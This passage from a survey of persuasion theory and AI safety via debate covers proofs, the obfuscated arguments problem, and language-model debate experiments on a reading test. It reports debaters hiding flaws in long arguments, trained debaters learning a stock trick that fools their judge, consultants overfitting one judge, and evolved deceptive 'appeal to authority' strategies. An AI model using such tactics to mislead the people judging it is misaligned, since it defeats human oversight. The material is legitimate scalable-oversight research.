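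For example, suppose the drug maker that may have no evidence has a competitor that has seen whatever the maker has seen and wants the drug to fail. The maker would publish good evidence and the competitor would publish bad evidence, so if both are silent, there is no evidence and the chance that the drug works is one half. A naive buyer who draws no conclusion from silence will also say one half. Without the competitor she would have been wrong, because the correct answer was one third.

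Each part of this argument can fail. A competitor who has not seen the evidence cannot publish it, so the naive buyer is wrong again. The same happens if the competitor sells a similar drug and prefers that the public hear nothing about either. If companies can forge results, the buyer faces two contradictory reports and cannot tell which is real. Two speakers who each want a fixed verdict, whatever the facts, convey no more by cheap talk than one does. There are exceptions when the question has several dimensions. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) cites a 2002 result by Marco Battaglini that two experts with the same knowledge can then generally reach an equilibrium that reveals everything they know. Roughly, the listener relies on each expert only where that expert has no reason to mislead her, so she has to know how each is biased.

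Gentzkow and Kamenica's own paper is again about speakers who choose what to investigate, and it opens with an example in which competition leaves buyers worse informed. Two firms each sell a drug that has a 20% chance of working for any given consumer. Half of consumers always buy whichever drug looks better. The other half buy the better-looking drug only if it is more likely than not to work for them. Each firm can either say nothing or let every consumer learn whether its drug would work for them. The table gives the share of consumers who buy from firm 1, followed by the share who buy from firm 2.

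| | Firm 2 keeps quiet | Firm 2 reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 keeps quiet | 25%, 25% | 40%, 20% |
| Firm 1 reveals | 20%, 40% | 34%, 34% |

Each firm sells more by keeping quiet, whatever its rival does, because some consumers always buy one of the two drugs, and what a firm reveals would usually send them to its rival. So neither firm reveals anything, although both would sell more if both did, and a cartel would tell consumers everything. If each firm can test the other's drug, however, each wants to expose its rival, and full revelation becomes an equilibrium.

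Their theorem generalizes the contrast. An environment is *Blackwell-connected* if each speaker, by adding information alone, can always produce any more informative outcome that all the speakers could produce together. In such an environment, competition never leaves the listener with less information than collusion would, whatever the speakers want. In any other environment, some set of preferences would make competition leave the listener with less. For a debate, this means each advocate needs access to evidence about the opponent's case as well as his own. The theorem only compares competition with collusion, so it does not guarantee that the judge learns the truth. Two competing speakers may still leave her ignorant if both prefer that.

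Competition can still help when speakers control only their own information. *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020) models identical rivals who disclose the quality of their own proposals to one listener. Each rival discloses more as the number of rivals grows, but disclosure becomes full only in the limit, as that number approaches infinity.

Gentzkow and Kamenica also assume that gathering evidence takes no money or effort, that the speakers start with no private knowledge, and that they move at the same time in public. If gathering evidence does take money or effort, each speaker may leave the work to the others. If speakers take turns, both may stay silent on a subject, each fearing that a disclosure would provoke a more damaging one from the opponent. No speaker in the model can drown out another's evidence with useless messages, because the listener processes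 everything without effort. A rival could do so if the listener were like Milgrom's inattentive buyer.

In a paper also titled *Competition in Persuasion*, Wu and Ye (2021) report an experiment comparing one sender with two competing senders who revealed information publicly and in turn. The results with one sender strongly supported Kamenica and Gentzkow's theory. The sender chose a noisy test, and the receiver followed its recommendation. Two senders revealed more in total, and receivers earned more, but the senders still did not reveal everything.

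Having more advocates can even leave a listener worse off if she has to pay to consult them. Thordal-Le Quement shows this in a model where she questions experts one at a time without knowing which are biased. The biased experts imitate the unbiased ones to discourage her from asking anyone else. She can also be worse off when the experts are more trustworthy, or even when consulting them is cheaper.

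### Two advocates or one neutral investigator

Courts in some countries rely on opposing lawyers, while others rely more on an investigator who is supposed to be neutral. Gentzkow and Kamenica describe two models that favour opposing lawyers, for different reasons.

In a 1998 model by Hyun Song Shin, two opposed advocates each receive an independent piece of evidence, which they can report or conceal but not falsify. Together they always give the judge more information than she would get by observing one such piece directly. Because the advocates have two pieces of evidence between them and a judge investigating alone has only one, we can infer little from this result about two advocates who have the same evidence.

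Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole (1999) model a principal who needs agents to find evidence but cannot observe how hard they work and can base their pay only on the final decision. They show that two advocates with opposed interests then serve the principal better than one unbiased agent, because the two either produce more information or cost less. A single agent who earns a bonus whenever the decision departs from the default, and who has found evidence for such a departure, has no reason to look for evidence that would cancel it, but an opposing advocate does. The argument suits AI debaters whose reward depends only on the judge's verdict, but it relies on the assumption that finding evidence takes effort, and it gives no reason to prefer two advocates when the evidence is already available.

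In almost all of these results, the listener lacks information but sees at once what follows from any facts she learns. Computer scientists have proposed debate as a way to also help a judge who can't work out everything that follows from the facts she has.

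## Debate as a method of proof, and arguments too large to check

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions that people cannot judge unaided. Two copies of a model see the same question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards the winner. After training, the model can answer questions without a debate.

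Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska, and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. Alice would lose if she now switched to Hawaii, because she would be conceding that Bali is better than Alaska. The debate ends when one debater no longer expects to change the judge's mind.

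The judge hears only one line of argument out of a vast number. But each debater steers towards the weakest point in the other's case, so if both are skilled, the result is also evidence about the lines they did not explore. Similarly, an amateur can get an idea of which of two Go professionals is better by watching one game and counting the score.

The proposal depends on Irving and colleagues' central claim that in this game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If so, an advocate who cares only about winning does best by being honest. They say that whether the claim holds in a given setting is an empirical question.

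### What two perfect debaters could prove

Irving and colleagues use complexity theory to show what kinds of problems debate might solve. The theory classifies problems by the resources a computer needs to solve them. A program runs in *polynomial time* if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as the square. *PSPACE* is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponentially many steps. One example is playing Go perfectly when the number of moves is limited.

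A polynomial-time judge who checks a proposed solution can handle NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to verify. Irving and colleagues prove that if two debaters play optimally and may take polynomially many turns, a suitable polynomial-time judge can decide any question in PSPACE. Most computer scientists believe PSPACE is much larger than NP, although nobody has proved it.

One example is counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims there are 170 primes below 1,000, when there are 168. The rules require her to say how many lie below 500. If she correctly says 95, her total implies 75 in the upper half, where there are only 73, so Bob challenges the upper half. Whatever she says, at least one of her two counts must be wrong, because they have to add up to her false total. After ten halvings, they disagree about a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime. The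 judge only has to add, subtract and run one test. If the limit had 300 digits instead of four, about a thousand halvings would be enough.

In this game, stronger optimization by both sides helps the truth because the dispute ends in a claim that the judge cannot get wrong. The searches that end up exploiting a scorer's errors have no such check. But Bob has to know the correct count for every range, and no existing computer could work that out for a 300-digit limit. The theorem gives the debaters unlimited computing power, and Irving and colleagues describe it as an analogy, not a prediction about real systems.

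### Guessing a digit from a few pixels

Irving and colleagues tried the idea without language on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Their judge was a small neural network trained to recognize a digit from a few randomly chosen inked pixels. Two debaters saw the whole image, and one argued for the correct digit while the other argued for a wrong one. They took turns revealing pixels, which they could not falsify. They chose each pixel with a search that simulated 10,000 continuations and used the judge to evaluate the results.

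| Judge accuracy | 4 pixels | 6 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Random pixels | 48.2% | 59.4% |
| Debate, liar not committed to one digit | 59.7% | 74.4% |
| Debate, liar committed to one digit | 85.2% | 88.9% |

Some of the improvement in the last row comes from the judge choosing between two digits instead of ten. The middle row is a fairer comparison with random pixels, because there the judge considers all ten digits and the liar wins whenever the judge picks a wrong one. In that comparison, debate adds 12 to 15 points. The last row is strict in another way, because the liar wins if any of the nine wrong digits would have succeeded.

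The liar succeeded mostly with 8s and 9s, probably because the rules let debaters reveal only inked pixels. This kept an honest debater from using the best reply to a false claim of 8, which is to reveal a blank spot where an 8 would have ink.

In the experiment, the judge had less information than the debaters but did not have to follow any reasoning. Irving and colleagues were less sure about human judges, who may reject a sound argument because they dislike its conclusion, or lose track of a long debate even if they can check every step. They also acknowledged that training a powerful AI system to be convincing sounds dangerous.

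### When the winning answer is the accurate one

In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) study a simpler game, the *feature debate*, in which they can calculate the best strategies. The world is a list of features, and the question is about some function of them. Both debaters know every feature, and each gives an answer between 0 and 1. They then take turns revealing true features until each has revealed *N*. The judge updates her belief by Bayes' rule, but unlike the listeners in most economic models of rival senders, she does not consider that the debaters chose what to show her. The debater whose answer is closer to her final belief wins.

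Suppose, for example, that a bridge is safe only if all four of its bolts are sound, and that the judge gives each bolt an even chance. All four are sound, so the correct answer is 1, but the judge's belief starts at 1/16. If each debater may reveal two features, the one arguing for safety shows the judge two sound bolts, which raises her belief to 1/4. The other reveals irrelevant facts about the paint. Her belief is then closer to 0 than to 1, so the answer 0 beats the answer 1, and the answer 1/4 beats both. If each debater could reveal four features, the first could show all the bolts, and the correct answer would win. If one bolt had been cracked, the debater arguing against safety could have proved the bridge unsafe by revealing that bolt alone.

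Kovařík and Carey prove that accurate answers win whenever each debater alone has enough turns to reveal all the relevant features. With one fewer turn, the winning answer can be as wrong as possible.

Some questions can't be settled until the judge has seen all the evidence. Suppose the answer depends on whether the number of cracked bolts is odd or even. A judge who thinks each bolt has a 50% chance of being cracked learns nothing about the answer until she has seen the last one. If she thinks cracks are rare, she is confident throughout, but each crack she sees reverses her opinion. A debater can also stall by raising an unlikely problem that the opponent must spend a turn explaining away.

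Debate works better when the arguments are independent pieces of evidence, like a list of pros and cons. Each argument then adds a fixed amount to the logarithm of the judge's odds, and both debaters present their strongest arguments. The remaining error is the difference between the amounts of evidence each side had no time to present. Suppose the judge starts at even odds, one argument for a claim is worth +3, and six arguments against it are worth −1 each. Together they give −3, or a probability of 5%. With two turns each, the judge hears +3 and −2 and gives the claim a probability of 73%. With four turns each, she hears +3 and −4 and gives it only 27%. A short debate therefore favours a side with a few strong arguments over a side with many weak ones.

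Kovařík and Carey also derive a warning sign that an experimenter can look for without knowing the correct answer. If reversing the order in which the debaters speak changes the result a lot, the debate is probably far from tracking the truth. But the absence of this sign proves little. In the bridge example, the order makes no difference, yet the winning answer is off by 75 percentage points.

In a feature debate, the debaters can report only details. In the prime-counting debate, by contrast, Alice makes a claim about a whole range of numbers. This commits her to consequences that Bob can attack, which keeps the debate short. Kovařík and Carey think such high-level claims are probably critical to the success of debate, but these claims also make possible the most serious known objection to it.

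### Flaws that neither side can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates in which people argued about physics questions before human judges. In their structured debates, the debaters broke each argument into subclaims and then examined one, as in the prime-counting example. Barnes and Christiano found rules that dealt with evasion and ambiguity, but could not fix what they call the *obfuscated arguments problem*. A dishonest debater can offer a long argument with a few flawed steps that neither side can locate. The honest debater knows the conclusion is false, but can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

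Their simplest illustration is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has factored. A quick test shows that it is not prime, so the honest debater says that it has prime factors and offers a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater picks some number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X, and therefore none at all. One of these two claims must be false, but the honest debater could reliably identify it only by factoring the number. If the dishonest debater splits each range repeatedly, the debate will almost always end at a small range that contains no factor.

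The dishonest debater can also claim that the honest proof contains a mistake and admit to not knowing where. So in both cases the judge sees a complicated argument, an opponent who insists that it contains a flaw, and a step that is correct when she checks it. If she trusts arguments that survive such a check, obfuscated ones will usually win, but if she distrusts them, she will also reject long arguments that are sound.

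Checking more steps helps only if the argument is small enough. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one flaw, a debate that ends at a random step has a 1 in 1,000 chance of landing on the flaw. Reaching a 95% chance of finding it takes about 3,000 such debates.

Barnes and Christiano think debate could handle the RSA example itself, because the honest debater could explain to the judge that factoring is much harder than testing for primality. Their physics examples look more like ordinary reasoning. The dishonest debater picks a plausible subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong, argues that it supports the answer, and then defends the subclaim in the same way. After many repetitions, the debater either is defending something true or has accumulated enough false assumptions to support almost anything. As far as Barnes and Christiano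 could tell, they could construct such an argument for every physics question they had studied.

Debates can be hard to judge even when nobody is trying to deceive, because experts often know things they cannot prove to a layperson. An engineer may be right to be 90% confident in an answer because she has seen hundreds of similar cases, but be unable to turn that experience into steps the judge can verify. Even the honest arguments in these debates grew long, and some would have required the judge to be at least 99% confident about individual steps, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable.

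They concluded that the complexity result had made them too optimistic. If the honest debater has limited computing power, the judge can essentially trust only what that debater can verify with its own resources.

### Writing out the whole argument

One reply is to stop debaters from summarizing steps they have not worked out. In the protocols of *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), Alice must write out the entire argument in steps that a person could check. Bob points to one supposed mistake, and the judge examines only that step. Bob can find any flaw by going through the steps, and if there is none, whichever step he picks will hold up. The RSA trick no longer works, because Alice would have to write out a check of every possible factor.

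Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this *doubly-efficient debate*, because the honest debater needs only polynomial time and the judge needs far less. They prove that the honest side has a winning strategy even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. In the basic version, the number of human judgments stays constant no matter how long the argument is.

Another version allows for disagreement among people. Suppose Alice reviews research on whether caffeine helps students learn and leaves out a study as flawed. She must say how likely a person is to agree that the study is flawed, for example 75%. If Bob challenges her, several human raters judge the study, and she wins if about three-quarters of them agree. The number of human judgments required now grows with the square of the conclusion's sensitivity to small shifts in such percentages. If the conclusion is very sensitive, debate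 saves no human effort.

These theorems assume that people could check the full argument given enough time, and that the debaters can predict human judgments very accurately. So they don't help the engineer who cannot spell out her reasons. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also leave open what happens when the judge is consistently wrong about some questions.

### Estimating the chance of a flaw

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returns to short debates but no longer requires the critic to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into a few subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for each one. Alice then picks one of his estimates and says whether it is too high or too low, and they repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach a question that a person can answer. At each stage, the protocol compares Bob's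 estimate for a claim with what his estimates for its subclaims imply. Alice gains if she predicted the direction of the discrepancy correctly and loses if she predicted it incorrectly.

Suppose Alice breaks a false claim into ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob can say that one is false and that each has a 90% chance of being true, so he can reject the conclusion without rejecting any particular step. If Alice picks a subclaim at random and bets that 90% is too low, she gains 10 points nine times out of ten and loses 90 points the other time, for an average of zero. In the earlier kind of debate, Bob would have to guess which subclaim was false and would usually lose.

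Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Alice can secure a certain minimum average payoff against any Bob if she can answer all her own subclaims and her argument is stable in a sense defined below. They also prove that for any dishonest Alice, some Bob can keep her average payoff below that minimum using computation comparable to hers. These results suggest a way to check on training without knowing the correct answers. Training has failed if Alice's average payoff stays below the minimum. If training succeeds and the assumptions hold, her answers are correct on nearly all questions.

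An argument is *stable* if small doubts about its subclaims cannot overturn its conclusion. If each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion may change with a probability of at most ρε, and a smaller ρ means a more stable argument. When two-thirds of the studies on a drug find that it works, the claim that most studies find this has ρ = 4, because overturning it would require discrediting a quarter of the favourable studies. A proof with 100 steps that must all hold has ρ = 100, because a 1% doubt about each step can add up to certainty that one of them is wrong.

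The protocol rejects a true claim if Alice cannot find a stable argument for it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as the safe way to fail, because the protocol cannot distinguish unstable arguments from obfuscated ones. They suggest sending mathematical subclaims, which are often unstable in this sense, to a program that verifies formal proofs. Their first definition of stability led to an error in the main theorem, which they corrected in the July 2026 revision.

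The theorem also has practical limits. The bound on Bob's computation includes a factor of 2^(3*q), where *q* is the number of subclaims at each stage. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but it constructs him using the correct answers, so training would have to produce him some other way. The guarantees concern average payoffs, so the judge may still be wrong in a particular debate.

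### Human checkers who make mistakes

Without a rival debater, a judge can also choose which steps to check herself. In 1992, Adi Shamir proved that a single prover with unlimited computing power can convince a polynomial-time judge of the answer to any PSPACE question if the judge's questions are partly random. His proof requires a computation with an exact mathematical definition, so it fails if some steps are human judgments. Debate does not have this restriction, which is one reason researchers turned to it.

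Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate needs two equally capable models, one of which is truthful. They construct single-prover protocols for arguments that rely on human judgments but would reach the same conclusion if a small fraction ε of those judgments changed. To defend a false conclusion, a dishonest prover must misreport more than that fraction. If ε is 1%, a random sample of 300 judgments would catch at least one false one more than 95% of the time. The protocols also have to verify the steps that connect the judgments.

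Such an argument can still hold if human judges make a few scattered errors, but not if a prejudice affects a larger share of their answers. Chen and colleagues cite a proof that no single-prover protocol works for every argument of this kind, because if the conclusion depends on every judgment being right, the judge has to check them all. An obfuscated argument with one fatal step depends on every judgment in this way.

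In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) allow for a person who makes mistakes while checking an AI system's claims. The person tests one detail of a claim at a time, rejects the claim at the first failure and accepts it after enough successes. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc assume limits on how often a false claim passes a check and how often the person errs. From these they bound the chance that the person accepts a false claim, whatever the AI system says in its defence.

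More checking is not always better, because each extra check can also reject true claims. Suppose a false claim passes each check 50% of the time and a true one passes 98% of the time, because the person checking occasionally makes mistakes. Five checks let through 3% of false claims and 90% of true ones. Ten let through 0.1% of false claims but only 82% of true ones.

The number of random checks needed depends on how likely each one is to expose an error. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, the organizer of a conference checks randomly chosen requirements of a schedule for conflicts. If there are 50 requirements and one conflict, a check finds it 2% of the time, so the organizer would need about 150 random checks to reduce the risk of missing it to 5%. Checking all 50 in turn would be quicker. Some mathematical claims allow much stronger tests. For example, a randomized test of a matrix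 multiplication exposes a wrong result at least half the time and takes far less work than redoing the calculation.

Zhang and colleagues do not measure how often people make mistakes in such checks. In their simulations, a second language model played the human, and the answers it accepted without asking for revisions were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others.

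## Debates about a text the judge cannot read

The theorems about debate assume that both sides play optimally. Several groups have tested whether debate between imperfect advocates helps a judge, using questions from QuALITY, a multiple-choice reading test on long stories and articles. A QuALITY question counts as hard if people usually get it right with unlimited reading time, but fewer than half do after 45 seconds with the text.

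Hiding the text from the judge gives the debaters an information advantage even if they reason no better than the judge. This made such experiments possible with the language models of 2023.

### Human debaters

The first results with this test were negative. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues had people write and judge the arguments, and reported that single-turn debates did not help people answer hard reading questions. A second study found the same for two-turn debates.

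In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael and colleagues (2023) introduced the version in which the judge sees only the parts of the story that the debaters quote. Their debaters were also people, and judges were more accurate after debates than after consultancies. They attributed the difference from earlier results to longer, more flexible debates in which the judge could take part. They found no benefit when the debaters were language models.

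### Language models as debaters

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) did find a benefit with language models. The researchers used science-fiction stories, mostly from the 1950s to the 1970s, that the judges were unlikely to know. They kept only questions that every reader without a time limit had answered correctly and considered unambiguous, and reduced the options to the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one.

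Two copies of a model each defended one answer for three rounds. They wrote at the same time, so each could respond only to the other's earlier rounds. Each debater could write up to 150 words per round and a consultant up to 300, so the judge read at most 900 words in either case. Without such limits, language-model judges favoured longer arguments, even when they were weaker.

The debaters could support their arguments with quotations from the story. A program searched the story for the quoted words, ignoring punctuation and capital letters, and marked each quotation as verified or unverified. The judge was told to trust only verified quotations. Debaters could therefore quote selectively but could not pass off invented passages as genuine. This is close to Milgrom's assumption that a salesman can hide evidence but not forge it. Because both debaters had read the whole story, either could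 quote what the other left out.

Khan and colleagues used best-of-*N* selection to make the advocates more persuasive, with GPT-4-Turbo as the scorer. The scorer had not seen the story, and the selection did not use the answer key.

In the main comparison, GPT-4-Turbo wrote the arguments using best-of-16. The table gives the accuracy of GPT-4-Turbo and human judges.

| | Model as judge | Human judges |
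|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

These figures come from only 47 questions, except the 60% for unaided people, which comes from a separate batch of 24. On a set of 400 questions, debate again did better than consultancy with every model Khan and colleagues tried as a judge. With the best judge, debate closed about 60% of the gap between having no help and being able to read the story.

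The human results come from 953 judgments by 21 people. Judges were significantly more accurate with debate than with consultancy, whether they read a finished transcript or could ask questions between rounds. Asking questions did not make debate judges more accurate, which surprised the researchers. Pooling several people's judgments of the same question raised debate accuracy to as much as 98%. Each person had read a different transcript of the debate, so pooling may have averaged out either the judges' mistakes or the debaters'.

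Khan and colleagues read the transcript behind every wrong human judgment. In 74% of the mistaken consultancies, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a consultant who was defending the wrong answer. When a consultant produced no contrary evidence, the judge could not tell whether the consultant was hiding it or had none. The same difficulty stops unravelling in economic models. In 67% of the mistaken debates, the debater on the correct side had chosen poor quotations, often leaving out a sentence from the story that would have settled the question. More skilled debaters should make that mistake less often, whereas more skilled consultants may hide the evidence better.

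### Measuring the truth advantage with chess ratings

Khan and colleagues held a tournament among 20 debaters to test whether more persuasive debaters help the judge more. The debaters were versions of four language models with different amounts of best-of-*N* sampling, or with a step in which another model criticized a draft and the debater revised it. In each match, the two debaters argued both sides of 291 questions.

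The researchers summarized the results with *Elo ratings*, which chess organizations use to rank players. If two debaters have ratings *E₁* and *E₂*, the first should win with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((*E₂* − *E₁*)/400)).

A debater's overall rating measures its persuasiveness and needs no answer key. With the key, the researchers could also give each debater separate ratings for defending correct and wrong answers. The truth advantage is the correct-side rating minus the wrong-side rating, in Elo points. When a debater argues against a copy of itself, this difference determines how often the correct side should win, and therefore the judge's accuracy.

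| Truth advantage in Elo points | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 300 | 85% |
| 400 | 91% |

An accuracy of 76% therefore corresponds to an advantage of about 200 points for the correct side, and 88% to about 350. If an improvement adds 100 points to a debater's ratings on both the correct and incorrect sides, the debater becomes much more persuasive, but judge accuracy stays the same. Accuracy rises only if the correct-side rating rises more than the incorrect-side rating.

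In this tournament, debaters had higher ratings when arguing the correct side, and the difference was larger for more persuasive debaters. On 400 other questions, where each debater argued against a copy of itself, judge accuracy also increased with the debater's overall rating. The trend held with three different models as judges.

However, the tournament compared different models as well as different amounts of optimization. The underlying model was the best predictor of a debater's rating, and a better model may be both more convincing and better at finding relevant passages. Best-of-*N* within a single model is a cleaner test of selection for persuasiveness. It also tended to raise accuracy, but the changes in persuasiveness were small at higher values of *N*. With GPT-4-Turbo as debater and judge, best-of-16 beat best-of-4 in only 53% of debates, and best-of-32 did no better than best-of-16.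 The relation between persuasiveness and accuracy was weaker when a model other than the judge selected the arguments.

The evidence for human judges is even weaker. Khan and colleagues had people judge debates by two lower-rated debaters, and they were less accurate than with the best debater. But the results for those two were very similar, although their ratings were 139 points apart and the better of them was only 62 points below the best debater. The ratings came from model judges, so people and models apparently differ in what persuades them.

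With consultants, judge accuracy instead fell as best-of-*N* made them more persuasive, and those defending wrong answers gained more than those defending correct ones. Khan and colleagues suggest that earlier training on human feedback had already made these models good at defending correct answers but poor at defending wrong ones, so selection had more room to improve the case for the wrong answer.

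### Training the debaters to win

Around the time of Khan and colleagues' experiments, Ansh Radhakrishnan at Anthropic used reinforcement learning to train versions of the company's Claude 2 model to debate. Each debater wrote one argument without seeing the other's, and its reward depended on how strongly the judge favoured its answer.

Training made the debaters more persuasive, and adding best-of-*N* made them more persuasive still. But judge accuracy was not strongly related to the debaters' ratings. Radhakrishnan thought the models' limited abilities were the likely reason. Training the judge on the correct answers alongside the debater did help, raising accuracy on new questions from 73.1% to 77.7%. A judge that saw no arguments stayed at about 67% despite similar training.

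In early runs, which trained only the debater, it also learned to open its case for the wrong answer by conceding that the correct one might look right at first glance, then claiming that a closer look supported its own. The judge favoured arguments of this form whatever the story contained. Training the judge in parallel solved the problem, but that requires an answer key.

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, 2024) succeeded where Radhakrishnan had not. They trained a small open model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, using a version of *direct preference optimization*. This method compares pairs of the model's own arguments for the same side and makes the model more likely to produce the one that persuaded the judge more. On 433 test questions, the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate with the fully trained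 debater than with the version that had only imitated earlier debates. The researchers did not use the correct answers to reward the debater.

The gain in accuracy is small compared with the improvement in persuasiveness. The trained debater beat its starting version 82.5% of the time, which corresponds to a rating gap of about 270 points. Average accuracy was 77%, and at that level 4 extra points of accuracy correspond to only about 40 points of truth advantage. The comparison is rough because a debater won in this tournament by getting the higher average confidence across both sides of a question, which exaggerates differences in skill. Even so, most of what the debater learned seems to have helped it argue either side.

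### An agreeable judge

Arnesen and colleagues also object to the earlier experiment's consultancy results because Khan and colleagues' judge agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time. When sides are evenly assigned, a judge who agrees that often can be right at most 60% of the time, as in the worked example at the start. A judge with exactly 90% approval and 54% accuracy would accept 94% of the correct answers and 86% of the wrong ones. Much of the decline in accuracy may therefore reflect a judge who gives in too easily, and might not occur with a more sceptical one.

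To test this, they trained GPT-4-Turbo on human judgments from the earlier experiments, so that its confidence better matched how often it was right. Before this training, the judge had agreed with consultants 72% of the time, even when the consultants had not been trained to persuade. Afterward, it agreed with the untrained consultant only 36% of the time and with the fully trained one about half the time. Its accuracy neither clearly rose nor clearly fell as the consultant became more persuasive, so the earlier finding that persuasive consultants make judges less accurate did not hold for this judge.

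Arnesen and colleagues then asked why debate works better than consultancy. In what they call *ensembled consultancy*, the judge assesses each answer's consultant separately, and the researchers combine the two verdicts. In *double consultancy*, the judge reads both consultants' arguments together, but neither consultant has seen the other's.

| | Average judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
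| Ensembled consultancy | 72% |
| Double consultancy | 75% |
| Debate | 77% |

Seven of the nine points between one consultant and a debate therefore come from hearing a case for each answer, without any replies. The judge was also as accurate after one-round debates, which allowed no replies, as after two-round ones. These results fit poorly with Irving and colleagues' idea that debate works because lies are easier to refute than to tell. Either these debaters were poor at refutation or the judge made little use of it.

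A rival may still matter during training. The number of quoted words in the debater's arguments roughly doubled during debate training. The consultant, which had no rival, quoted less as training went on, although that trend was barely significant. By the end, 98% of the material it quoted in its second speech had already appeared in its first. The researchers also had GPT-4o, which they had not trained, judge the arguments. Its verdicts had a correlation of 0.98 with the original judge's for the various debaters, but only 0.51 for consultants. Some of what the consultant had learned apparently worked only on the judge it trained against.

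### Strategies evolved for persuasion or for truth

None of these experiments compared selecting for persuasiveness with selecting directly for correct verdicts. Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) did so in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, changing the debaters' instructions but not the models. They started with 35 short instructions in seven categories, such as logic, flattery, authority and deception. In each of 20 generations, they discarded the worse half of each category and had a language model write new instructions based on the rest. One version of the experiment kept the instructions that won the most debates. The other rated pairs of instructions by how often the judge reached the correct answer, which requires an answer key.

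The main outcome was the *generalization gap*, which is judge accuracy on the questions used for selection minus accuracy on new ones. Selecting for persuasion gave a smaller gap than selecting for truth in 10 of 12 combinations of model size and number of questions. The headline difference of 13.94 percentage points comes from the smallest model and a set of only three questions, so each question accounts for 33 points of accuracy. With 100 questions, the differences ranged from about half a point to three points, and selecting for truth gave the smaller gap in one of the three comparisons.

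One would also expect a small gap when selection never uses the correct answers, since it cannot favour instructions that happen to suit the answer key. A small gap does not mean high accuracy, because a strategy that is equally bad on old and new questions has no gap. Test accuracy is more relevant here, and Reedi and colleagues report that strategies selected for persuasion often matched or exceeded the test accuracy of those selected for truth.

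In a run with the smallest model and ten questions, they also found a correlation of 0.89 between a strategy's rating and judge accuracy on new questions. But the researchers deliberately kept the strategies in one of the seven categories incompetent. Including bad strategies can produce a high correlation even if persuasiveness and accuracy are only loosely related among the good ones.

Logical strategies led for most of a run with 100 questions, but deceptive ones overtook them in the last two generations. The evolved deceptive instructions were for the debater to present itself as the leading authority and stress that experts agreed with it, although expert opinion has no bearing on what happens in a short story. Reedi and colleagues advise against selecting for persuasion alone because it can reward deception.

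### What the advantage depends on

Khan and colleagues tested how much their results depended on quotations. Judges were least accurate when the advocates could argue but not quote, because an advocate for the wrong answer could invent a story in which that answer was correct. Judges were most accurate when they saw only quotations, and they chose the wrong answer more often when arguments were added.

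Debaters in this setting persuade largely by finding good evidence. Stronger debaters used more and longer verified quotations, and 81% of the human judges who answered a questionnaire said they based their decisions mostly on quotations. This reliance on quotations makes it more plausible that truth and persuasiveness rose together, but it also means the result may not carry over to arguments that nobody can check. Khan and colleagues accept this limit and expect debates on other subjects to need their own kinds of evidence, such as experimental data in physics.

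Verified quotations can also mislead. In one debate that Radhakrishnan published, the debaters disagree about where a character named Dan takes another named Blote, who wants to find a time machine factory. The correct answer is a prison. The debater arguing for the wrong answer accurately quoted a passage in which Dan looks up a company called "Time, Incorporated" and directs Blote to it. The other debater quoted the decisive passage, in which Dan thinks of a place "where they do time" and the two pass through a barred door. But the program had marked this quotation as unverified, as it would after even a small copying error. A judge who followed the instructions strictly would have to discount the best evidence in the debate.

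The judge also has to use the labels that mark quotations as verified or unverified. With Khan and colleagues' first instructions, the model judge was just as accurate after the researchers relabelled one side's verified quotations as unverified, so it was ignoring the labels. The labels made a difference only after the researchers wrote stricter instructions.

The advantage may also come from the debaters' own training. Developers had trained these models to be honest, and a model told to defend a wrong answer would sometimes concede. When Khan and colleagues gave the debater on the wrong side advice on how to deceive, judge accuracy went up, usually because the debater admitted that its answer was wrong. They therefore gave both sides the same instructions and worked to make concessions rarer, but could not rule out that the models were still somewhat reluctant to defend wrong answers.

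Such reluctance would inflate the truth advantage, but it does not easily explain why the advantage grew. Selecting the most convincing of 16 arguments should remove concessions, and removing them would help the wrong side more. Arnesen and colleagues also found a gain after training their debater to win on both sides. Neither experiment used a model that was trying to mislead its judge for reasons of its own, and Khan and colleagues say it is unclear whether debate would work with such a model.

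The selection pressure was also modest. Choosing from 16 candidates gives a KL divergence of 1.8 for each argument, by the formula given earlier for best-of-*N*. An upward trend over this range could be followed by a decline with stronger selection, as in the earlier example of a pool with a few polished falsehoods. Arnesen and colleagues applied more pressure, but to a small model, and they say it is unclear whether the trend in the earlier experiment continues among GPT-4-level debaters.

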